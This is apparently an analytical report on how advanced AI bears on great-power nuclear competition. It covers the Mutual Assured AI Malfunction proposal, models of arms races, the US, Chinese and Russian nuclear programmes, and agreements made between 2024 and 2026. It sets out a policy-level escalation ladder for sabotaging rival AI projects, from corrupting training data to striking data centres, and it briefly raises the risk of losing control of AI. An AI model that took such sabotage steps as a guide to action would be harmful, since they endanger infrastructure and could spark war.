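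The case for expecting threats of force relies on history. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, so fear of a rival's future strength can lead to plans for war that are never carried out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government facing a threat to its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would find it hard to justify attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computer project. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

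A state could also enlarge its nuclear force as insurance. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but could also start a destabilising arms race. Lawfare predicts that states will take high-risk steps to keep their nuclear threats credible. A larger nuclear force may be the most practical option for Russia.

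Extra warheads could overwhelm a missile defence that uses AI, but they would not help if a cyberattack using AI stopped the launch order. Putin, Xi and Trump have not publicly given a rival's lead in AI as a reason to build more warheads.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to manage these fears by making sabotage an open threat. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any major power that tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The United States and China would deter each other, and other states could join in.

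The threat would rise in steps:

1. Spies watch the rival's AI developers.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting data.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI, or begins a wider conflict.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival finishes its AI. MAIM can work only if each government can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, knows that the other is prepared to use sabotage, and can recognise a limited attack on a data centre as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, including some by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. *Part III* of a series on AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie,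 2025) describes another possibility, chips with a built-in processor that could verify what the owner had used them for.

Rivals must also remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments not to bury or fortify their largest data centres, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They would put the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and hostile small states, which conflicts with keeping rivals vulnerable because a network that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to less cautious intruders.

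Russia fits poorly into a system of mutual sabotage because it has no frontier AI project for others to threaten, so its rivals would have to deter it with other penalties. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's AI or stealing the rival's best models.

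### Thresholds, dispersed chips and escalation

Critics of MAIM argue that no clear event would trigger sabotage. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves by degrees. A government could add computing power and automate a little more research each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. MIRI also says the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

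Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a usable threshold, and that by most forecasts it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating an attack would have to be to provoke that response.

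The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while progress inside an AI company is much harder to see. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate how much AI was speeding up research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and it would have to decide whether its estimate justified an attack.

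Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are also spread across many places and owners. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms will eventually reduce the need for giant data centres.

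Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects still depend on sites too large and hot to hide underground easily. The original paper estimates that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They also intend MAIM only as a way to gain some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. When the leading countries are about six months apart, a six-month delay could erase the lead. Sabotage can therefore be worthwhile even if its effects are temporary, though the attacker may have to repeat it.

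The most serious danger is that sabotage leads to war. If AI companies improve their cyber defences, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, missiles may be their rivals' only remaining credible threat. An attacker might also hit the wrong data centre. Since all three countries have nuclear weapons, a misjudged strike could start the war the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. An agreed series of steps would at least give governments time to negotiate before anyone used missiles. They are right that governments could attack AI projects even if no one had proposed MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare those attacks in advance and leave their own data centres exposed, which could make an attack more tempting in a crisis.

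Delaney estimates the chance that the arrangement would work if the United States were ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of success. The figures are personal judgements, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

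### The case for a democratic lead

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, and that a democracy should do it first. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could spread surveillance and repression, perhaps permanently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, whereas one just ahead of a rival would risk being overtaken if it slowed down.

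This argument has some force if a rival is close behind and determined to win. But a six-month lead allows at most six months of extra caution, and only if the government chooses to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, and that China might go to war before the United States achieved one.

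Their paper warns that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of the AI. If people lost control, no country would have the advantage it had raced for.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two countries to explain their opposition to racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country:

| Outcome | Racers' view | After adding the risks of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
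|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the racers' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But a country that thinks its rival might race should still race, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, and loses nothing if the rival doesn't.

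The case against racing therefore depends on whether a country's own choice affects its rival's. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. With the payoffs in the last column, the United States would get 1 by racing. If it held back and there was a 50 per cent chance that China would race anyway, it would get 1.5 on average. Restraint would be the better choice if that chance was below two-thirds. The authors intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold has no special meaning. But the example shows why both sides of the debate argue so much about Chinese intentions.

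Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is promoted almost entirely by American organisations. China also has less computing power than the United States, which fits their view. However, a country that wants to avoid dependence on foreign AI may behave much like one that wants to dominate, and American planners have to judge China's aims from outside. If they respond by racing, they could give China a reason to do the same.

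A mutual halt might serve both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model to show that a moratorium on superintelligence need not conflict with a state's self-interest. Critics of a halt reply that each country would be tempted to continue secretly, and that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

### Less time for testing and diplomacy

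Racing could also leave less time to find out whether an AI system is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. If a thorough evaluation takes four months, a company that releases a new model every six months has two months left for repairs. If a race cuts the interval to three months, the next model is ready before the evaluation ends. Faster AI could help with the testing, but companies under pressure would also want to use it to improve their next model.

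Test results are useful only if a company that discovers a dangerous flaw is willing to delay the model, and a government afraid of losing the race may press it not to. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

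Diplomats cannot speed up their work as easily as AI developers can. The United States and Russia needed about a year to negotiate New START, although they had decades of experience with similar treaties and weapons they could count. An AI lead that lasts six months could appear and disappear before negotiators agreed on what to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that an agreement will also be harder to reach if more countries develop advanced AI, and that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible.

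## How much of the nuclear build-up AI explains

When one country adds nuclear weapons, its rivals have a reason to add their own, with or without AI. A simple mathematical model shows roughly how far such a race could go without any new technology. The dates of the main nuclear decisions help narrow down which ones AI could have influenced.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

After the First World War, the British meteorologist Lewis Richardson tried to describe arms races with differential equations, the kind of mathematics he used for the weather. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, set out his original model. Each country's arms grow every year by

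growth = *k* × (rivals' arms) − *a* × (own arms) + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly a country reacts to its rivals' weapons, and *a* measures how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constant *g* is grievance, the hostility that would lead a country to arm even if its rivals had no weapons. It can be negative if relations are friendly.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *k* is 0.2 and *g* is 10 weapons a year. Two identical states then stop at 100 weapons each. At that level, fear of the rival adds 20 weapons a year and grievance adds 10, but cost removes 30. In general, two states' arsenals level off if the product of their *a* values (here 0.09) is larger than the product of their *k* values (0.04).

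If a third identical state with 100 weapons joins the race, each state reacts to 200 rival weapons instead of 100. Fear now adds 40 weapons a year to each arsenal, so each grows by about 20 a year at first and then faster. Each state would have about 440 weapons after ten years and 1,380 after twenty. The arsenals of three identical states can level off only if *a* is larger than 2*k*, which is 0.4 in this example.

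Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, also found that a race of all against all has no limit, because each country fears an alliance of the other two. But Russia and China behave more like partners than enemies. If they ignored each other's weapons and reacted only to American ones, the three arsenals would settle after all, though only after many decades and at a much higher level:

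| Who reacts to whom | Where the arsenals settle |
|---|---|
| Two states, each to the other | 100 each |
| Three states, each to both of the others | Nowhere |
| Three states, two of them partners who ignore each other | 500 for each partner, 700 for the third state |

Slow reactions could also upset the balance. Faria and Martynyuk study a version in which governments respond late to all weapons, including their own. With the numbers above, the balance between two states would break down if the delay exceeded about 3.1 years, and nuclear programmes take much longer than that. However, a government knows the size of its own arsenal without delay. If only its knowledge of the rival is out of date, the two states still reach a balance, however long the delay.

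The model treats states as identical and leaves out much about real ones, including their budgets, factories and elections. It also has no term for technology, so it could account for AI only through a change in one of its constants, most obviously *k*.

Applied literally, the model greatly overestimates China's build-up. The United States and Russia have about 8,100 warheads in their military stockpiles. If China had started with 200 and reacted with a *k* of 0.2, it would have added about 1,560 warheads in the first year. It added about 80 a year between 2019 and 2024. For decades before that it kept a small arsenal, even in the 1980s, when the two larger powers had more than 60,000 warheads between them. The size of the rival arsenals therefore cannot explain why China began to build quickly when it did.

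### When governments made the main decisions

Most of the nuclear programmes now under way are older than the AI systems that people might blame for them:

| Year | Nuclear programme | AI at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Russia starts building the first of its current class of missile submarines | A computer beats the world chess champion a year later |
| 2010 | The Obama administration commits to modernising American nuclear forces | Neural networks transform image recognition two years later |
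| 2018 | Putin presents six new weapons | Project Maven has been analysing drone video for less than a year |
| 2020 | China starts its first large new silo field; the United States starts building the first Columbia-class submarine | OpenAI releases GPT-3, an early large language model |
| 2023 | A commission set up by Congress warns of two nuclear peers | ChatGPT is less than a year old |
| 2026 | New START expires; the Pentagon reviews its nuclear plans | American forces use AI on a large scale to select targets in Iran |

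The American and Russian programmes began too early for AI to have caused them, but the Chinese case is less clear. Independent researchers found the silo fields in satellite images in the summer of 2021, and Beijing must have decided to build them some time before work began. By then Chinese planners could have read about Project Maven, and Lieber and Press had argued in 2017 that better sensors were exposing hidden weapons. Language models came too late to influence the decision, but Chinese planners could already have feared software that searches images.

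The later growth of China's arsenal does not follow progress in AI either. According to Acton and Panda, the American government put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2019 and the low 600s in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Growing from about 600 to 1,000 would mean adding an average of 67 warheads a year, slightly fewer than in the previous five years. These are rough estimates, and 1,000 is a minimum, but they give no sign that China sped up warhead production as AI improved.

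### Why China is building

Chinese strategists worried about whether their nuclear forces could survive an attack long before AI became prominent. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, discusses American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons as threats to China's ability to retaliate. A conventional missile accurate to within a few metres could destroy a launcher, and a president might be more willing to order that attack than a nuclear one.

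China had good reason to worry about whether it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang simulated a Soviet attack on China's nuclear forces in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. China had relied on the attacker's uncertainty about whether a few missiles might survive, and better methods of finding missiles could reduce that uncertainty.

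China's new silo fields don't show whether fear of AI played a part in its build-up. Satellites can easily find silos, but a government that expected AI to expose its truck-mounted missiles might stop relying on concealment and instead give an attacker more targets than it could destroy. At two warheads per silo, attacking more than 300 new silos would take over 600 American warheads. China could also have built the silos in response to accurate conventional weapons, or to be able to launch on warning, and neither explanation requires AI.

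Concern about survivability explains why China would want a larger force, but not why it wants one this large. The Pentagon's explanation is that a stronger nuclear force could deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that the Chinese leadership sees a larger arsenal less as a tool for a particular war than as a way to make the United States accept China's rise.

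These accounts are compatible, and both fit the timing, because China's relations with the United States worsened sharply in the years before the silos appeared. The war in Ukraine may have strengthened China's decision by convincing Beijing that nuclear threats can keep outsiders from intervening directly, but it could not have caused the decision, because the silo fields were already under construction when Russia invaded in February 2022.

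Prestige probably matters less to China than to Russia. Acton and Panda point out that China's political power rests on its economy, diplomacy and conventional forces, and that Beijing doesn't emphasise its nuclear growth. A government that wanted more warheads mainly for status would probably advertise them. However, China did display nuclear missiles at its September 2025 parade.

Official Chinese papers do not acknowledge a rapid build-up. The 2019 defence white paper says that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level its security requires and does not take part in nuclear arms races. It accuses the United States of undermining strategic stability by adding to its nuclear, space, cyber and missile defence capabilities. It discusses intelligent warfare as a general trend rather than as a reason for more warheads. Since the "minimum level" rises if the threat does, Beijing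 can add warheads without announcing a change of policy.

### Why Russia is modernising

Russia's programme mainly replaces ageing Soviet missiles and submarines. Missile defence more clearly influenced the unusual weapons that Putin presented in 2018.

The war in Ukraine has since given Russia another reason to value its nuclear forces. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* links Russia's retreat from arms control partly to the conventional military weakness the war exposed. It also mentions China's move toward nuclear parity. If Russia is quietly reacting to Chinese weapons as well as American ones, the situation is somewhat closer to the three-state race that never stabilizes.

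Status also affects how many warheads Russia deploys. Acton and Panda suggest that nuclear arms control may be the only area in which the United States treats Russia as an equal. They expect that if the United States loaded stored warheads onto its missiles, Russia would do the same, both to protect its force and because it considers parity politically important. On military grounds alone, Russia might be able to leave some of those warheads in storage.

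Russia has also contributed to the competition between the United States and China. It developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles of medium range. The treaty's collapse in 2019 freed the United States to build non-nuclear missiles of that range for use against China. Russia designed the 9M729 for other reasons, but the missile helped increase the conventional threat that already worried Chinese planners.

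### American modernisation

The American programme began partly as a political bargain. In 2010 the Obama administration needed Republican votes in the Senate to ratify New START, and in return it promised money to modernise the weapons that the treaty would leave in place. The submarines, missiles and bombers were ageing, so a replacement programme would probably have come eventually, but domestic politics affected its timing and size.

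Acton and Panda cite a Congressional Budget Office projection of $946 billion up to 2034 and say that this money buys a force of roughly the same size and structure as the old one. Their account fits the published programmes better than the common description of the programme as an expansion, since the Columbia submarines and the new ICBM, Sentinel, replace existing weapons. The Quincy Institute, for example, writes that the $1.7 trillion plan would make the American arsenal larger than any other country's within several decades.

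Manufacturing capacity also limits how fast the United States could expand its arsenal. Warheads of a new design need new plutonium cores, known as pits, unless engineers can reuse old ones. The official goal is 80 pits a year, but Los Alamos, the only laboratory now making them, has recently produced fewer than ten a year. Even at 80 a year, making 1,000 pits would take more than twelve years. The United States would therefore begin an expansion by moving warheads out of storage, which requires neither new pits nor AI.

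### The two-peer problem

For most of the nuclear age the United States planned against one rival of similar strength. The *two-peer problem* is the question of how many nuclear weapons the United States needs against Russia and China together. In *Integrating Strategy and Capability Development for Deterrence in the New Security Environment*, Ford (2026) ranks it first among American security challenges. In 2023 the congressional commission on strategic posture said the United States needed to prepare for both rivals.

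The number of warheads the United States needs depends on what they are for. American war plans include *damage limitation*, which means destroying or intercepting enemy nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they could do. For this purpose, the United States needs more warheads as the number of enemy targets grows. If destroying 300 Chinese silos required 600 warheads, that would use about a third of the 1,770 the United States deploys, leaving fewer for Russia. Planners might also fear that Russia and China would fight together, or that one would attack while American forces were busy with the other.

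A country that wants only to retaliate has a much easier task. It needs enough surviving warheads to cause unbearable damage to both rivals, and that number doesn't change when China builds another hundred silos. Critics of a build-up argue that the United States could never meaningfully limit the damage from a war with Russia or China, because both would adapt to make sure their forces could survive an attack. Supporters reply that allies will not trust American protection unless the United States can hope to survive a nuclear war fought on their behalf. Acton and Panda doubt that more warheads would reassure a country such as Denmark, whose territory the American president has threatened.

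They also describe a compromise in which the United States would keep the ability to attack the nuclear forces of one rival, probably Russia, and accept a less ambitious plan for the other. If the United States tries to cover both, they expect it to load more warheads, Russia to do the same, and China to raise its own requirements. The United States would then have more targets than when it started.

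This sequence resembles the three-state model, except that it would happen in jumps over decades because governments buy weapons in large batches. It can start without AI, but it requires each government to react strongly to the others' weapons. The American commitment to damage limitation makes the American reaction stronger.

### Colby's remarks of August 2026

The Pentagon may now be moving away from that commitment. At Strategic Command's annual conference on 5 August 2026, the Pentagon's head of policy, Elbridge Colby, said a review of nuclear plans would look for "rationally employable, limited options", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). He did not directly say whether the United States would deploy more strategic warheads to match the growing number of Russian and Chinese targets.

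In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby fears a local, conventional war that could escalate through limited nuclear use more than a "mass attack" on the United States. He favored a wider choice of less destructive weapons because a president might refuse to use large ones over a limited interest. Acton and Panda had already called this reasoning unpersuasive in July. About 425 deployed American warheads have lower-yield options, and a president unwilling to use those could also decline to use new ones.

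Colby said of China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". This comes close to admitting that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, which American governments have traditionally refused to do. NBC News reported the same day that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) argues that this change, if made, could remove the main justification for a larger strategic force while increasing the role of tactical weapons.

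Ankit Panda was more cautious when he spoke to Breaking Defense. He thought the choice to put regional weapons first suggested that the United States would not try to stay ahead of both Russia and China at once in the short term, though he expected it to keep some ability to limit the damage each could inflict. He said the two-front problem was "being punted for another day".

Congress may not want to wait. It has already provided money to reopen missile tubes that the United States closed on Ohio-class submarines to comply with New START, and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on its ICBMs. A congressional staffer complained to NBC that the review was out of line with Trump's wish to make the nuclear deterrent "great again".

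The review is also unlikely to reassure China, because the Pentagon does not intend to publish it. Chinese planners can see the United States reopening missile tubes on its submarines and funding Golden Dome, but their only evidence that it had given up trying to disarm them would be leaks and a few sentences from Omaha.

### Whether any government cites AI as a reason

No American, Russian or Chinese public document appears to give a rival's AI as the reason for building more nuclear weapons, and each government gives other reasons. In 2018 Putin cited missile defence. In its white papers, China describes a minimum force and blames American policy. In the published accounts of the Omaha conference, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, talk about escalation and regional war, and the State Department's Christopher Yeaw talks about the shorter-range nuclear weapons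 of America's adversaries.

The closest evidence comes from researchers rather than governments. Chinese military studies that raise concerns about American AI may reach the people who decide how many missiles to build, but the published accounts of those studies date from 2026, years after the silos appeared. Acton and Panda list the possible threat from Chinese AI to American submarines as a future uncertainty, along with missile defence and cyberweapons, not as a cause of the present build-up.

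The lack of a public document citing AI as a reason for more warheads means more in the American case than in the Chinese one. American officials have to persuade Congress, largely in public, and they readily cite competition with China when asking for drones, software and data centres. If AI were also a strong argument for warheads, somebody would probably have used it. China doesn't publish the reasoning behind the size of its force, and no government likes to admit that a rival might be able to find its hidden weapons, so Chinese officials could have made this argument in secret. Russia publishes more about when it might use nuclear weapons than about why it has a particular number of them.

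### Past cause, present accelerator and future risk

AI explains almost nothing about the American and Russian nuclear programmes so far. It could explain a small part of China's, because China may have feared that AI would help an adversary find its nuclear forces, but that fear would only have added to older worries about conventional weapons and missile defence. Without AI, China would still have had a vulnerable force, a dispute over Taiwan and a rival that was building interceptors. It is hard to name a Chinese nuclear programme that would clearly not exist if AI had not advanced after 2015.

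The evidence that AI is speeding up the build-up now is only slightly better. China is testing AI to help its missiles get past defences, and all three countries are interested in AI for warning or command. These programmes change how nuclear forces work more than how many weapons they contain. The end of New START affects the number of weapons more immediately. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty, so China's new warheads helped to end the limits on the American and Russian arsenals.

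AI may even slow the American programme a little. According to Acton and Panda, the nuclear laboratories compete with private companies for technical staff and pay less. AI companies are now among the richest of these competitors, so a physicist who might have worked on warheads may work on language models instead.

The future risk is greater because AI could make governments react more strongly to weapons that already exist. In the two-state example, raising *k*, the strength of that reaction, from 0.2 to 0.25 doubles the level at which the arsenals settle, from 100 weapons to 200. At 0.3 they never settle. Better search software could raise *k*. The same hundred American warheads would worry China more if it believed software could direct them to its missile trucks. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a modest increase in fear could lead to a large increase in weapons.

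AI could also increase the demand for nuclear weapons by changing the balance of conventional forces, even if it had no direct effect on nuclear forces. During the Cold War, NATO relied on American nuclear weapons partly because it believed its conventional forces were weaker than the Soviet bloc's. Acton and Panda think the United States could come to rely on them in this way again if its conventional advantage in the western Pacific keeps shrinking. AI would contribute to this if Chinese drones and targeting software sped up that decline. Russia could come to depend on nuclear weapons for the same reason sooner, since it is the weakest of the three in AI.

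Evidence of AI's influence would probably appear first in the choice of weapons. If China feared AI-assisted search, it might spend more on hiding its missile trucks and test whether satellites could find them. If the United States feared that its submarines could be found, it might spend more on quieter ones or spread its warheads among more bombers and missiles. A rise in the number of warheads would be harder to attribute to AI, because all three governments have several other reasons to want more.

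## Agreements and channels meant to limit the danger

Since November 2024, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders have made four known commitments on AI, nuclear war or both. None is a treaty, limits the number of any weapon, or lets one government check what another is doing.

| Where and when | Parties | Form | On nuclear weapons | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | US, China | Matching statements | People should control the decision to use them | Careful development of military AI |
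| Washington, September 2026 | US, China | Separate statements | Nothing on the two countries' own arsenals | A dialogue, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US, China, Russia | Joint declaration | Nuclear war must never be fought; a dialogue on risks | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US, China | Spoken account by one American official | Nothing specific | People to take part in major military actions |

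### The Lima statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the commitment. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV repeated it in October 2026 in a short history of American-Chinese talks on AI, so the Chinese government still seems to stand by it.

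The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly to keep people involved in every action critical to informing that decision or carrying it out. A country that let software assess an incoming attack without an officer checking the result would break the 2022 promise, but it could still comply with the Lima statement if a person gave the order to fire. Even Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, might comply, because an officer in a bunker made the final decision.

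The statement is a political promise with no legal force, and there was little follow-up. American and Chinese officials had first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. CCTV's history of these talks lists no other meeting until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. China had also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

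### The Washington dialogue and incident channel

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both points the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The official American and Chinese versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.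 The difference is trivial, but it shows that an American summary of what Xi accepted can go further than the Chinese one.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first proposed the channel to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before the summit, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He wanted it to cover AI incidents that affect national security. Neither government has publicly defined such an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each would tell the other. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's network would presumably count. A fault in missile-warning software would matter far more for nuclear risk, but armed forces would be very reluctant to report one.

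Commentators compare the channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, an encrypted telegraph link nicknamed the "red telephone" that opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders themselves decided when to send a message, so the hotline did not need a definition of an incident. An AI channel depends on lower-ranking people noticing that something has gone wrong and having permission to report it.

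It is also unclear whether the AI channel is operating. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American organisation that promotes ties with Asia, told CCTV that he understood it had started, but in a speech on 10 November Bessent described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models. A longer version of the same news agency story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he wanted to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

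ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum between their armed forces on preventing crises and communicating during them. This could be more useful in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel, but China's Foreign Ministry gave few details.

The White House does not want these talks to grow into regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump again rejected global rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

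### The Shenzhen declaration

The three presidents issued a joint declaration on 19 November 2026, and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The first three of its four points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

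Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it jointly in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin announced a higher state of readiness for his nuclear forces. The statement may discourage threats a little, but it clearly does not prevent them.

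The promised three-way dialogue could be more important, because China has usually stayed out of such talks. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

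The presidents also committed themselves to strategic stability. Since May 2026, Trump and Xi have used this phrase for their countries' relationship as a whole, not only nuclear forces. Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments mean different things by it even in this broader sense. In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship. The subjects Xi discussed under it were trade, drugs, migration, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, so the plan may contain nothing about nuclear weapons.

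### Bessent's account of a pledge on military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

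The first version would cover a small drone that chooses its own target after losing its radio link, and armies are already buying drones that can do this. The other two would allow such a drone and let each government decide what counts as major. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as major.

China does not appear to have confirmed his account. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, the same general wording he used in September. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted to cooperate on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Neither report mentions military decisions.

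Bessent may still be right despite that omission, since leaders often say things in private that officials leave out of public summaries. The pledge would also require little of China and fit what Xi says in public. But the trip had produced few other results for Bessent to present, and he is a treasury secretary who was describing a military matter from memory. Udinmwen (2026) noted eight days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Until China publishes something similar, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment, though it is two years older and narrower.

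### Where Russia stands

The Shenzhen declaration is the only commitment Russia shares with the United States and China. Russia is not a party to the Lima statement, the Washington channel or the understanding that Bessent described. Putin spoke in Shenzhen about paying attention to certain uses of AI, but he did not say which uses or promise that a person would always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

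In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted that people should keep control of them, but it wants each state to choose its own form of control and opposes new binding rules. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Russia's practice may be safer than its diplomacy suggests, because no government has an obvious interest in giving up the power to start or prevent a nuclear war. The main exception is a surprise attack that kills the leadership, the case Perimeter was built for.

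### What a human decision leaves untouched

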